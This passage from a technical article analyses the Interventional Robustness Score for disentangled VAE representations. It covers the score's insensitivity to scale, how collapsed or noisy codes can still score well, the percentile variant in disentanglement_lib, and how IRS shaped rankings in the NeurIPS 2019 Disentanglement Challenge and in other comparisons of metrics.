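The maximum is meant to expose faults like the rare jump, which lowers the latent's R² by 0.2% and halves its IRS. Small influences that add up have a similar effect. In the fourth row, each nuisance factor accounts for only 7% of the latent's variance, but together they can move it by 0.9 in either direction, almost as far as $g_1$ can.

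IRS rates the latent in the last row as nearly pure, even though it fully encodes both colour and size. With colour fixed, changing the size moves the latent only 0.5 from its average, compared with a largest deviation of 5.5. IRS measures movement relative to the latent's range, so a factor stored in small steps has little effect on the score, even if it is easy to read off.

The mixed three-factor code of Sepliarskaia and colleagues, which had a FactorVAE score of 1, also gets a low IRS. If its factors take the same ten values as those in the invented codes, its IRS is about 0.38, close to the 0.33 of a perfectly even mixture.

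IRS does not require a linear relation between latent and factor. If each latent of code A is the cube of its factor, MIG and SAP fall but IRS is still 1. Carbonneau and colleagues consider this lack of assumptions the main advantage of all scores that work by fixing factors. IRS is also 1 if the code stores every factor twice, or an angle as its sine and cosine, because each of those latents depends on only one factor. So IRS, like DCI disentanglement, measures modularity. It does not measure compactness or whether every factor has a latent.

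### What the weights do

Multiplying a latent by a constant changes the numerator and $M_j$ by the same factor, so $D_j$ stays the same, but the latent's weight in the overall average changes. Suppose a code has two latents, $g_1$ and $g_3+g_4$, with best entries of 1 and 0.5 and largest deviations of 1 and 2. Its IRS is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.67. Halving the second latent raises the IRS to 0.75 and doubling it lowers the IRS to 0.60, although the code contains the same information in all three cases.

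Suter and colleagues chose these weights because a plain average would count inactive latents as much as active ones. With the weights, a collapsed latent whose mean deviates from its average by at most 0.01 counts about 1% as much as an active latent with a largest deviation of 1. This works as long as some latents are active, but because only the ratios between weights matter, it fails when every latent barely varies, as in codes C and D.

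### The algorithm and its cost

To estimate the score from a data set with known factors, the procedure encodes every image and counts how often each combination of factor values occurs. It groups the images by the value of the tracked factor and computes the weighted average of the latent in each group. It then splits each group into subgroups by the values of the nuisance factors and finds the largest distance between a subgroup's average and the group's average. Finally, it averages these largest distances over the groups, weighted by group size.

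The running time grows linearly with the number of images, because each image belongs to exactly one group and one subgroup, and a hash table finds both in a single look-up. The number of images needed is a bigger problem, because the number of combinations of factor values grows exponentially with the number of factors. Continuous factors must also be cut into bins. Wider bins put more images in each subgroup and make the averages steadier, but the score then misses finer movements.

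Complete, noise-free grids such as dSprites simplify the work. When one factor is fixed and all the others are set, exactly one image is left, so every subgroup is a single image. With $N_i$ values of factor $i$, the average of the largest disagreements becomes

$$\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{a} \max_{x \text{ with } g_i = a} \big|\bar z_j(a) - z_j(x)\big|.$$

For the invented codes, fixing any one factor gives ten groups of 1,000 images. Fixing the camera height in MPI3D gives three groups of 345,600 images.

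Suter and colleagues argue that outliers generally don't distort the maximum, because it compares averages. On a grid, however, each subgroup's average comes from a single image, so one oddly encoded image per group is enough to determine the whole numerator. This sensitivity is useful if it exposes a real weakness of the encoder, but not if the image itself is flawed.

### The version in disentanglement_lib

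Google Research's *disentanglement_lib* includes IRS. Locatello and colleagues describe the score with a maximum over the nuisance factors, as in the original definition, but the library's routine, irs.py, appears to depart from that definition in three ways.

- By default it uses the 99th percentile of the disagreements in each group in place of the maximum. The denominator is still a true maximum.
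- It computes the score on a random sample of images, even when the full grid is available.
- It drops latents whose mean has a variance of exactly 0, and it returns a score of 0 if none are left.

The percentile protects the score from single odd images, but it can only raise the result. Codes A and B keep their scores of 1 and 0.5. In code B, $g_2$ is at one end of its range in a fifth of the images, so the 99th percentile is the same as the maximum. The latent that sums all four factors rises from 0.25 to 0.36, because it reaches its extreme values only when three nuisance factors line up. The latent with the rare jump rises from 0.50 to almost exactly 1, because the jump occurs in only 0.1% of the images and the percentile discards it. Suter and colleagues introduced a worst-case measure to catch this sort of latent, which the library's default would miss.

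Dropping constant latents avoids dividing 0 by 0. But the cut-off is zero, so the rule removes the three exactly constant latents of code C and keeps $z_1$, which the FactorVAE score's threshold would discard. Anyone comparing IRS values from two papers should check which quantile and how many images each used.

### The case for using it

Suter and colleagues trained five models on dSprites, each with ten latents: an ordinary VAE, an annealed β-VAE (in which the permitted KL rises during training), a DIP-VAE, a FactorVAE and a β-TCVAE. They scored each of the 50 latents with IRS and two measures of modularity, Eastwood and Williams' disentanglement score with random forests and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score, which compares how much mutual information a latent shares with each factor.

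IRS mostly rose and fell with the mutual-information score, but some latents scored high on mutual information and low on IRS. The main example is the sixth latent of the DIP-VAE, which ranked in the top 18% on the random-forest score and the top 33% on mutual information, but in the bottom 4% on IRS.

Plots of this latent show why. Its average value is almost linear in the sprite's scale, so it predicts scale well. But with scale held fixed, changing the horizontal position, vertical position or orientation changes it a lot. Each of these relations is noisy, and part of the effect appears only when several factors change together, so it has little influence on measures that compare one factor with one latent at a time. The third latent of the same model follows vertical position and hardly changes with anything else, and all three of its scores were high.

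If the grasping robot used a model that predicts the object's size from the sixth latent, the model would work on most images but could be badly wrong when the object sits in an unusual place. This claim rests on an interpretation of the latent's behaviour, and the comparison of scores does not measure how often a downstream model would fail.

Suter and colleagues recommend using IRS alongside the information-based scores, with the balance depending on the application. They point out that a disentangled structure often comes with a loss of information, and they report informativeness next to IRS in their comparison. Researchers still combine scores this way. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) ranks models by their average position on four measures, one each for independence, disentanglement, informativeness and robustness to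 interventions, and uses IRS for the last.

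## Why a collapsed code can score well on IRS

Code C has a KL term of about 0.00002 nats, and no decoder can recover a factor from its samples, yet its IRS is 1, the same as code A's. Code D is pure noise, and its IRS is also above 0. The table below compares the IRS of the four invented codes with their KL terms, assuming an encoder standard deviation of 0.03 for codes A and B. The first IRS column uses the original definition by Suter and colleagues, and the second uses the percentile that appears to be the default in disentanglement_lib.

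| Code | KL term (nats) | IRS, maximum | IRS, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, separate | 12.8 | 1 | 1 |
| B, mixed | 13.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, faint trace | 0.00002 | 1 | 1 |
| D, faint noise | 0.0002 | about 0.15 | about 0.36 |

Code C therefore ranks above code B, which keeps all the information about all four factors.

### Scale cancels out

IRS is one minus a ratio of two distances. Both shrink in proportion when a latent shrinks, so the score stays the same while the KL term vanishes. For example, a latent might have mean $a\,(g_1 + 0.5\,g_2)$ and encoder variance 1. With $g_1$ fixed, changing $g_2$ moves the mean by up to $0.5a$ from its average. With all factors free, the mean can reach $1.5a$. The score is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.67 for any $a$ above 0, however small.

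| Scale $a$ | KL term (nats) | Largest movement, $g_1$ fixed | Largest movement, all free | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.67 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000000025 | 0.00005 | 0.00015 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

In code C the only varying latent follows $g_1$ alone, so the first distance is 0 and the score is 1 at every scale.

The last row is a special case because the library returns 0 when every latent is exactly constant. The IRS of code C would therefore fall from 1 to 0 if its remaining variation disappeared. Training rarely removes all the variation. Even in the linear model of Vu and colleagues, the mean code keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Rounding can remove what is left, because the 32-bit numbers that most networks use are about a billionth apart near 0.01, and smaller variation around that value is lost. If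 any larger variation remains, the library does not treat the code as constant.

IRS is insensitive to scale, which is an advantage for the encoder whose outputs are small but precise. That encoder has an IRS of 1, while its FactorVAE score can be 0. But IRS cannot distinguish that encoder from code C, because the IRS formula omits the encoder's variance.

### Lost factors cost nothing

The overall IRS averages over latents, each scored by its best factor, so factors have no terms of their own. If no latent follows $g_4$, then $g_4$ is not the best factor for any latent, and its absence from the code does not affect the score.

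If we set the latents of code A to a constant one at a time, the IRS stays at 1 even when the code encodes only one of the four factors, while MIG and the FactorVAE score fall from 1 to 0.25. A code with ten latents that all copy $g_1$ also has an IRS of 1.

Losing information can even raise the score. Consider three latents, $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3 + g_4$. Their best entries are 1, 1 and 0.5, and their largest deviations are 1, 1 and 2, so the IRS is

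$$\frac{1\times 1 + 1\times 1 + 2 \times 0.5}{1+1+2} = 0.75.$$

If the third latent collapses to a constant, the IRS rises to 1 because the only latent that mixed factors is gone, even though the code has lost two of its four factors. Heavier regularisation can therefore raise the IRS of a model with more latents than factors by collapsing its most entangled latents.

### Noise doesn't score zero

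Fixing a factor should not make Code D's latents any steadier, because they follow no factor. The code still scores above 0 because IRS compares extremes from groups of different sizes. Among 10,000 normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, the one furthest from the average is typically about 4.0σ away. Fixing a factor leaves 1,000 of the 10,000 images, and the furthest of 1,000 values is typically about 3.4σ away. The score is therefore 1 − 3.4/4.0 ≈ 0.15, all of it due to the smaller group.

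Smaller groups raise the IRS of a noise latent. One joint of the robot arm in MPI3D has 40 positions, so a sample of 10,000 images contains about 250 for each. The most extreme of 250 values is about 3.0σ from the mean, which gives an IRS of about 0.24. A latent's score is its highest entry across the factors, so the factor with the most values usually determines the score of a noise latent.

If the routine replaces the maximum with the 99th percentile, the numerator becomes 2.58σ, but the denominator is still a true maximum. The score for code D is 1 − 2.58/4.0 ≈ 0.36. This version of the score also rises with the number of images, because the maximum keeps growing while the percentile doesn't. With a million images, the maximum is about 5.0σ and pure noise scores about 0.49.

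The shape of the noise matters even more. The leftover means in a collapsed network could follow many distributions, so the figures below are illustrations for 10,000 images in groups of 1,000.

| Faint noise | IRS, maximum | IRS, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between two limits | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Normal | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Laplace (more outliers than the normal) | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Constant on 99.5% of images, a jump on the rest | about 0 | 0.99 |

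In the last row, the latent jumps on 50 of the 10,000 images, or about five in each group of 1,000. The percentile excludes the ten most extreme images in a group, so the latent appears constant whenever a factor is fixed. The denominator still includes the jumps, so the score is near 1 even though the latent is unrelated to every factor. Using the maximum instead of the percentile gives a score near 0, because nearly every group contains a jump.

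A network could plausibly produce such a latent, because many encoders use units that output 0 until their input crosses a threshold. A faint mean that depends on a rarely active unit would be constant for most images.

### Why the weights don't help

IRS weights each latent by its largest deviation, so inactive latents count for little as long as at least one latent is active. Suppose $z_1 = g_1$ and the other three latents are normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest deviations are 1 for the first latent and about 0.04 for each of the others, so the three noise latents get about a tenth of the total weight. The IRS is 0.91, whereas an unweighted average of the latents' scores would be 0.36.

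If $z_1$ then collapses to $0.01\,g_1$, its largest deviation is 0.01. Each noise latent now has four times the weight of $z_1$, because the noise has outliers and the evenly spaced factor $g_1$ has none. The IRS drops to 0.22, or 0.41 with the percentile. If the noise's standard deviation is ten times smaller, at 0.001, $z_1$ again has the largest weight, and the scores are 0.54 and 0.65.

These collapsed codes are all equally useless to a decoder, but their IRS can be almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on which of several negligible patterns is largest.

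### The same pattern in trained models

When Suter and colleagues compared five models on dSprites, models with higher IRS had lower informativeness, apart from ties. They measured informativeness as how accurately random forests predict the factors from the code.

| Model | IRS | Informativeness | DCI disentanglement, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Annealed β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
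| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.23 |

The β-TCVAE has the highest IRS, the lowest informativeness and the lowest forest-based disentanglement. Suter and colleagues give two reasons for its weak forest score. Its original developers did not count shape as a factor when they tuned it, and the model ends up with only a few active latents. Neither problem lowers IRS, because a missing factor has no term in the average and an inactive latent has almost no weight.

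None of these models has collapsed completely, and the gap between 0.74 and 0.82 is modest. The comparison covers five models on one data set, with the settings from their original papers, so it illustrates the trade-off but does not establish how general it is.

Locatello and colleagues found that, for most scores, a model with a lucky random seed and a poor regularisation strength could score higher than one with an unlucky seed and a good strength. IRS was an exception on some data sets, where it clearly followed the regularisation strength. On most data sets, IRS also correlated more strongly than the other scores with quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error and the KL term. It correlated little with the other disentanglement scores.

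They also found that one model, DIP-VAE-I, consistently had a lower IRS than the other methods, although it was comparable to them on every other score. Its loss contains the penalty

$$\lambda_d \sum_j \big(\mathrm{Var}(\mu_j) - 1\big)^2,$$

which pushes the variance of every latent's mean towards 1. A latent with a constant mean costs the model $\lambda_d$, so its mean code cannot cheaply go flat. With ten latents and five factors, as on dSprites, the spare latents have to vary with something, and a spare latent that responds to several factors lowers the IRS. This explanation is an inference from the loss, but it fits the exception well.

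IRS can favour codes with fewer working latents even when no model has collapsed completely. In *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019) trained six kinds of VAE with 20 latents on the toy version of MPI3D, starting each from a pretrained VAE to prevent collapse. β-TCVAE had the highest IRS, 0.646, and DIP-VAE-II the lowest, 0.340. Yet DIP-VAE-II had about twice as many latents in use as the others, and its decoded images changed in promising ways when the researchers moved one latent at a time.

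### A competition that ranked by IRS

The clearest examples come from the NeurIPS 2019 Disentanglement Challenge, a public competition that the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems organised on AIcrowd. Entrants submitted training code. The server trained each model on images that the entrants could not see and computed IRS, DCI, the FactorVAE score, MIG and SAP with disentanglement_lib. According to AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019 Disentanglement Challenge Rules*, the organisers ranked the entries on each score and added up each entry's five ranks, and the lowest total won.

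The competition's final ranking used real MPI3D photographs in stage 1 and photographs of objects that had not appeared before in stage 2. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019 : Disentanglement Challenge* shows the final stage 2 ranking of 11 entrants. The runner-up's scores match those that Seitzer, Foltyn and Kemeth (2020) report for their own stage 2 entry in *NeurIPS 2019 Disentanglement Challenge*. The last two columns below apply the competition's rule to the published scores, with and without IRS.

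| Place | FactorVAE | DCI | SAP | MIG | IRS | Sum of five ranks | Sum without IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.658 | 0.621 | 0.164 | 0.392 | 0.570 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.893 | 0.589 | 0.192 | 0.268 | 0.447 | 18 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.621 | 0.348 | 0.161 | 0.250 | 0.609 | 19 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.523 | 0.404 | 0.159 | 0.237 | 0.642 | 21 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.481 | 0.346 | 0.148 | 0.350 | 0.556 | 27 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.559 | 0.196 | 0.097 | 0.159 | 0.615 | 31 | 27 |
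| 7 | 0.571 | 0.332 | 0.111 | 0.182 | 0.544 | 31 | 22 |
| 8 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.043 | 0.008 | **0.805** | 40 | 39 |
| 9 | 0.508 | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.546 | 41 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.432 | 0.194 | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.539 | 45 | 35 |
| 11 | **0.000** | 0.070 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.664 | 45 | 43 |

The last-placed entry has a FactorVAE score of 0.000 and the lowest DCI and SAP, but it has the second-highest IRS, 0.664, compared with the winner's 0.570. The eighth-placed entry has the highest IRS, 0.805, and the lowest MIG. Its FactorVAE score of 0.136 is about what guessing among seven factors would give. The runner-up has by far the best FactorVAE score but the lowest IRS.

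Across all eleven entries, the ranks by IRS correlate negatively with the ranks by each of the other four scores (coefficients between −0.26 and −0.45). The other four correlate strongly with one another (0.74 to 0.92). With so few entries, the negative correlations are weak evidence on their own.

The last-placed model had probably collapsed, though the organisers published no KL values to confirm it. Its FactorVAE score of exactly 0 means that no latent passed the variance threshold. A healthy encoder with small outputs could also fail the threshold, but its DCI and MIG would be high, whereas this entry's are 0.070 and 0.013. A barely trained network would have similar scores, and its code would be just as uninformative.

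The eighth-placed entry is a less certain case. At least one of its latents passed the threshold, and one such latent is enough to give a score near chance.

Noise alone does not easily explain an IRS as high as 0.664. For 10,000 images with 250 in each of the smallest groups, normally distributed noise scores about 0.24 with the maximum and 0.36 with the percentile. Noise with many outliers could score higher if the library's default percentile applied. A faint trace of the factors could also explain the score, and Bonheme and Grzes found such traces in the means of collapsed latents. A trace that follows one factor twice as strongly as another scores 0.67, as in the table of scales above, and one that follows it four times as strongly scores 0.80.

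The linear model gives one reason why a single factor might dominate the trace left in a collapsed code. When the decoder's noise has a fixed variance $s^2$ and the encoder and decoder take turns to update, each round multiplies a weak signal along a direction of variance $v$ by about $v/(\beta s^2)$. Under heavy regularisation all signals shrink, but those in the directions where images vary most shrink slowest. If one direction has twice the variance of another, the ratio of its signal to the other's grows about a thousandfold in ten rounds. If that direction follows one factor, such as the background colour, the remaining code depends almost entirely on that factor and its IRS is near 1. Real networks update the encoder and decoder together by gradient descent, so their signals may not shrink in this order.

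### How the ranks rewarded high IRS

If IRS were left out of the rank sums, the entry that scored 0.805 would fall from eighth place to tenth, behind two entries that beat it easily on FactorVAE, DCI and MIG. The last-placed entry tied with the tenth at 45 points but would have been eight points behind without IRS. The top five places would stay the same, but the winner's lead over the runner-up would shrink from six points to one.

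Individual submissions to the private leaderboard show similar swaps. The scores in the table come from the "Additional Information" fields on each submission's page, because AIcrowd's general submissions list shows a FactorVAE score of 0.000 for every entry. Each score's rank is in brackets.

| Submission | FactorVAE | DCI | SAP | MIG | IRS | Mean rank | Mean rank without IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
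| 13116 | 0.000 (23) | 0.135 (22) | 0.010 (32) | 0.020 (24) | 0.681 (6) | 21.4 | 25.3 |
| 13114 | 0.373 (19) | 0.215 (17) | 0.046 (19) | 0.135 (19) | 0.482 (35) | 21.8 | 18.5 |
| 12734 | 0.282 (5) | 0.213 (4) | 0.000 (6) | 0.000 (6) | 1.000 (1) | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 12738 | 0.492 (2) | 0.273 (3) | 0.016 (4) | 0.040 (4) | 0.465 (7) | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 12874 | 0.614 (4) | 0.542 (2) | 0.101 (15) | 0.169 (17) | 0.755 (2) | 8.0 | 9.5 |

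These appear to come from the private round of stage 1, which had 35 entrants. The ranks of submissions 12734 and 12738 go no lower than seventh, so the server probably ranked them against only the few entries it had graded by then. Mean ranks can therefore be compared within each of those pairs but not across the whole table.

AIcrowd's page for submission 13116 lists a FactorVAE score of exactly 0. The submission ranked sixth on IRS and between 22nd and 32nd on the other four metrics. Submission 13114 scored higher on those four but had the lowest IRS of the 35 submissions. Because of IRS, 13116 finished ahead, with a mean rank of 21.4 against 21.8.

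In the other pair, submission 12734 has an IRS of 0.99998, with MIG and SAP both exactly 0. Submission 12738 was better on all four of the other scores but finished only slightly ahead, at 4.0 against 4.4. Submission 12734 may not have collapsed, because zero gaps also occur when two latents are identical. Its FactorVAE score of 0.282 is close to 2/7, the value for a code that holds two of the seven factors cleanly. A code made of exact copies of two such latents would fit all the numbers except perhaps DCI, which depends on how the trees treat the lost factors. Such a code would carry some information but would have lost five factors without lowering its IRS.

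A high IRS does not prove that a code has collapsed. Submission 12874 came second on both IRS and DCI, with a FactorVAE score of 0.614. The fourth-placed entry in stage 2 came third on both IRS and DCI.

### What the participants noticed

Seitzer, the runner-up in stage 1, wrote in *NeurIPS 2019 Disentanglement Challenge* (2020) that IRS seemed to rise with β in his experiments, and that it can therefore stay high when training collapses and the KL term approaches zero. This is the most direct published statement of the claim, but Seitzer reports no measurements of IRS at different values of β.

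Seitzer used this to explain why 25 of the 35 entries on the public leaderboard had a higher IRS than his, though most of them scored much lower on the other metrics. His entry had the board's best FactorVAE score, 0.848, and an IRS of 0.598. The default submission, supplied by the organisers as an example, had an IRS of 0.6199. AIcrowd's page for submission 8620 lists the same IRS, with a FactorVAE score of 0.0, a DCI of 0.0998 and a MIG of 0.0104, so that submission is probably the default model with few or no changes. It ranked 70th on IRS among several hundred submissions, and between 269th and 315th on the other scores.

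Both of Seitzer's entries were also scored on the same real MPI3D photographs. For stage 2, Seitzer and colleagues first trained the image-preparation network to recognise the factors in simulated data. The FactorVAE score rose from 0.792 to 0.992 and DCI from 0.527 to 0.809, while IRS fell from 0.623 to 0.547. They attribute this to the extra training strengthening what was already strong and weakening what was weak, and warn that such models are sensitive to settings and random seeds. The two entries also differed in their network sizes and β schedules, so the drop in IRS has no single established cause.

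Other entrants' results follow the same pattern. Among one participant's five consecutive entries in the submissions list, the entry with the lowest DCI (0.168) has the highest IRS (0.645), and the two with the highest DCI (0.312 and 0.322) have the lowest IRS (0.555 and 0.599).

### What a high IRS means

Code C's IRS of 1 is correct as a measure of modularity, because one latent weakly encodes a single factor and the others encode nothing.

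*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) supports this narrow reading of IRS. Most disentanglement scores had weak or negative rank correlations with IRS, even when the factors were independent. But Minimality, a score meant to detect latents that contain no information beyond their own factor, correlated strongly with IRS on every data set. A latent that contains almost no information can easily meet that criterion.

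A high IRS is misleading when it is used to measure the quality of a whole code, as it was in the competition's rank sum. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* also averages ranks that include IRS, but it leaves out Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score because that score has a high chance level. The calculation for code D shows that IRS has a chance level too, about 0.15 to 0.5 for normally distributed noise, depending on the version and the number of images. However, the paper's ranking also includes DCI informativeness, on which an empty code should rank near the bottom.

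Suter and colleagues describe the score as the degree to which a latent is isolated from other influences, "assuming" that it captures its factor. The formula measures the isolation without checking that assumption, which is reasonable for a latent that a user has already found to be informative.

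## Why the metrics rank models differently

Code C has an IRS of 1 and a FactorVAE score of 0, and its other three scores lie in between. The table gives all five scores for each of the four invented codes. Every score uses the mean code, and where versions of a score differ, the table gives the lowest and highest values.

| Code | FactorVAE score | DCI disentanglement | SAP with R² | MIG | IRS |
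|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, separate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C, faint trace | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 or 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| D, faint noise | 0 | about 0 with trees | about 0 | about 0 | 0.15 to 0.36 |

Code A has the highest value in every column, although code C ties with it on IRS and can tie on DCI. Code B keeps all the information about the factors and code C keeps almost none, but only the FactorVAE score is reliably higher for B. MIG and IRS are higher for C, and the order on DCI and SAP depends on the version of the metric.

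### Four sources of disagreement

The metrics rank models differently partly because they measure different properties. MIG and SAP measure compactness, while the FactorVAE score, DCI disentanglement and IRS measure modularity. Code B has neither property, yet it scores 0.5 on the modularity metrics and 0 on MIG and SAP.

The scores also average over different things. MIG, SAP and the FactorVAE score fall by about $1/K$ for each factor missing from the code. IRS does not fall, and neither does DCI if its importances are raw weights.

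Those two differences are enough to reverse a ranking. For example, one damaged copy of code A has lost its fourth latent but is otherwise perfect. Another keeps all four factors, but a 10-degree rotation mixes each pair of latents, so 3% of every latent's variance comes from a second factor.

| Score | Fourth factor lost | Slightly mixed |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE score | 0.75 | **1** |
| SAP with R² | 0.75 | **0.94** |
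| MIG, 20 bins | **0.75** | 0.45 |
| DCI disentanglement, Lasso | **1** | 0.70 |
| IRS | **1** | 0.85 |

The mixed code is better for predicting all four factors, and the incomplete code is better for providing three clean controls. In the table, whether a metric measures compactness or modularity doesn't determine which code it ranks higher. SAP and MIG both measure compactness but rank the codes differently, and so do the FactorVAE score and IRS, which both measure modularity.

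The scale of the latents can also make the metrics disagree. If every latent of code A shrinks a hundredfold and the encoder's variance rises to 1, only the FactorVAE score falls to 0, because of its variance threshold. MIG, SAP with R², DCI with Lasso and IRS all stay at 1.

The scores also have different chance levels: 0.25 for the FactorVAE score with four factors, about 0 for MIG and 0.15 to 0.36 for IRS. Carbonneau and colleagues suggest rescaling the FactorVAE score so that guessing gets 0. Subtracting the chance level and dividing by 1 minus the chance level turns code B's 0.5 into 0.33. The same correction turns its IRS of 0.5 into 0.41 if IRS uses the maximum and 0.22 if it uses the percentile, while its DCI of 0.5 hardly changes. The three scores of 0.5 in the table are therefore not equally far above chance.

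### Six methods on the same images

Abdi and colleagues compared six methods on MPI3D-toy, the five mentioned earlier and InfoVAE, a variant that Shengjia Zhao and colleagues designed to keep the code informative. All six models had the same network and training schedule. To combine each model's five scores, Abdi and colleagues divided each score by the highest value in its column and added the results. The last column below is their published sum minus the IRS share.

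| Method | DCI | FactorVAE score | SAP | MIG | IRS | Normalised sum | Sum without IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.392 | 0.458 | 0.132 | 0.203 | 0.646 | 4.71 | 3.71 |
| FactorVAE | 0.389 | 0.449 | 0.136 | 0.203 | 0.577 | 4.61 | 3.72 |
| β-VAE | 0.373 | 0.501 | 0.135 | 0.212 | 0.517 | 4.60 | 3.80 |
| InfoVAE | 0.381 | 0.523 | 0.128 | 0.210 | 0.514 | 4.59 | 3.80 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.385 | 0.587 | 0.127 | 0.188 | 0.358 | 4.35 | 3.80 |
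| DIP-VAE-II | 0.359 | 0.584 | 0.111 | 0.163 | 0.340 | 4.02 | 3.50 |

β-TCVAE wins on the sum of all five scores and drops to fifth of six without IRS. The drop says more about the sum than about β-TCVAE, because five of the six methods then lie within 0.1 of one another and the top three are level to two decimals.

The sum of all five scores puts the methods in the same order as IRS alone. Dividing each score by its column's maximum gives every column the same maximum but not the same spread. The lowest IRS is 53% of the highest, while the lowest DCI is 92% of the highest, so differences in IRS affect the sum far more than differences in DCI. Adding ranks instead of scores, as the NeurIPS competition did, avoids this problem. By rank, β-TCVAE still comes first on all five metrics, and β-VAE comes first when IRS is left out.

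IRS and the FactorVAE score rank the six methods in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be an exact reversal). The FactorVAE score is the outlier in these results. It correlates negatively with all four other metrics (−0.46 to −0.89), while IRS correlates fairly well with DCI, SAP and MIG (0.52 to 0.83). In the competition, IRS was the outlier. With six models and one reported value each, either pattern could be partly luck.

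The two DIP-VAE models account for most of the reversal because they have the highest FactorVAE scores and the lowest IRS. The extra active latents of DIP-VAE-II could plausibly explain both results. A spare latent that responds to several factors lowers IRS, which averages over latents. It rarely lowers the FactorVAE score, because the vote depends only on the steadiest latent in each batch. Having more latents also makes it more likely that each factor has a latent that follows it.

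Collapse is unlikely to be the cause here. Every model started from a pretrained VAE and was trained with a loss that pulled the KL term towards a target that rose to 25 nats, far more than the 13.9 needed to identify one image.

None of the six models produced decoded images that looked truly disentangled, and the promising images came from DIP-VAE-II, which has the lowest sum. Abdi and colleagues concluded that all five scores are inadequate. That is a strong conclusion to draw from images of one random input per model, and they acknowledge that they searched too few settings and trained too briefly.

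The older beta-VAE score can show a similar mismatch. Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021) retrained β-VAEs on dSprites in *β-VAE Reproducibility* and got almost perfect scores, but by eye the models had usually learned only about two of the five factors well. The score also depended on which factors the test included. With β = 4, the median was 95% when the test left out shape, as the original β-VAE paper had done, and 77% when it included shape.

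### Agreement across 14,000 models

Locatello and colleagues trained 14,400 models, enough to separate the effect of the metric from luck. They trained six methods at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds each, on eight data sets. Five of these are standard benchmarks, and the other three are versions of dSprites with coloured sprites, a noisy background, or a background cut from Munch's *The Scream*. They scored every model with the five metrics, as well as the beta-VAE score and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score.

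How well the metrics agreed depended on the images. On dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, all of them correlated strongly except the modularity score and, in part, IRS. On the other data sets, including MPI3D, the correlations were mild. The most closely correlated pairs were the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores, and MIG and DCI disentanglement. Two metrics that seem interchangeable on dSprites may therefore not be interchangeable on harder images.

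Locatello and colleagues describe the FactorVAE score as a test of whether fixing a factor fixes a latent, and IRS as a test of whether changing a factor changes only its own latent. In theory, the two tests should be equivalent for independent factors, but the scores did not correlate strongly. They suspect the cause is how IRS is computed. Unlike the FactorVAE score, IRS uses a worst-case distance, averages over latents and has no variance threshold, and any of these differences could be responsible.

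Measurement noise is a poor explanation for why the metrics rank models differently. When Locatello and colleagues computed every score twice, the rankings were stable for every metric with 10,000 images. With only 100 images they were much less stable, though the FactorVAE score and IRS were the most stable. IRS ranks models nearly the same way each time, but differently from the other metrics.

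Two of the models on Shapes3D look about equally disentangled, judging by the images produced by varying one latent at a time, but their scores are far apart.

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE model scores twice as high as the DIP-VAE-I model on MIG, but DIP-VAE-I scores clearly higher on DCI. Locatello and colleagues lean towards DIP-VAE-I because one latent of the FactorVAE model slightly changes the object's shape. Storing some factors in two latents each would produce scores much like those of DIP-VAE-I. Shapes3D has six factors, and a code that stores four of them twice and two of them once has a MIG of 2/6 ≈ 0.33 and a DCI disentanglement of 1.

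Random seeds also affect how models rank. Locatello and colleagues found that the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in each score on average, and that method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed, so a comparison that trains each method once, as small studies often do, can easily rank two methods in the wrong order.

They then tested how well a good result on one metric predicts a good result on another. They picked the method and regularization strength that scored best on one metric and one data set, trained a new model with those settings and a different seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the new model did at least as well.

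| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different metric | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Random choice would give about 50%. Switching to another metric on the same images reduces the benefit of tuning about as much as switching to entirely different images. If a developer tunes a model on MIG and a user judges it by the FactorVAE score, most of that benefit is lost.

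The metrics disagree partly because they fill in their factor-by-latent tables differently. When Locatello and colleagues applied one reduction formula to tables from different methods, the rankings of the models changed, and the size of the change depended on the data set. The rankings changed less with the MIG and SAP formulas than with DCI disentanglement. So MIG and SAP correlate less than two compactness scores should, mainly because MIG fills its table with mutual information and SAP uses the accuracy of a support vector machine.

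### Codes with a known answer

Several researchers have checked the scores on hand-built codes like A to D, for which the right answer is known.

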